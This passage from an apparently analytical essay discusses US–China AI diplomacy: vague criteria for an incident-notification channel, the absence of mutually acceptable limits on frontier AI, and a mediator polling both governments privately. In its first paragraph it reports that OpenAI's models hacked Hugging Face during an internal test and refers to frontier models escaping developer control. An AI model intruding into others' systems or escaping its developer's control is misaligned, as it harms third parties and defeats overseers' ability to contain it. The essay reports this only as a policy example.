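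Their main weakness is vagueness. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The United States would have had to tell China about this under a rule covering any frontier model that escaped its developer's control, but not under one covering only intrusions into the other country's computers. The broader rule would give more warning, but each alert would also reveal something about what a laboratory's unreleased models can do. A drafting assistant could usefully set out several such rules, apply them to the same list of past incidents and let officials choose, although two competent diplomats could do most of this work in a week.

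### Terms for limits on frontier development

Nothing in the public record suggests that the two governments currently have terms for limiting frontier AI that both would accept. Trump wants to leave the technology where it is, Bessent rules out a pause, and China's foreign ministry rejects calls to slow down. Neither government has proposed a cap, offered inspections or said what it would want in return. Chips are the subject most likely to support a trade, but the United States was tightening its chip controls the same week its president was in Shenzhen.

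This does not prove that the zone is empty. A government that would accept a limit might still deny it in public, either to get better terms or to keep its companies investing. Bessent also said that the United States can't pause because China won't, which leaves open what it would do if China were willing to pause. Officials who say this may mean it, or they may be using it as an excuse.

A neutral mediator could test whether both governments would accept a specified cap by asking each in private and reporting the answers only if both said yes. This would be easier than holding a summit. But saying yes would not commit either government, and one might do so only to learn whether its rival was willing to slow down.

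The calculation suggests that American beliefs matter most. If the United States is the favourite, it has the higher threshold, and a warning in a Chinese party journal will not lower it. American officials would have to conclude that the race is more dangerous than they now say, which a serious accident could persuade them of, or that their lead is smaller, which a strong Chinese model could persuade them of. Either could happen quickly. Until then, an assistant asked for a package that both governments would sign today should probably say that it cannot find one and list the assumptions that would have to change.
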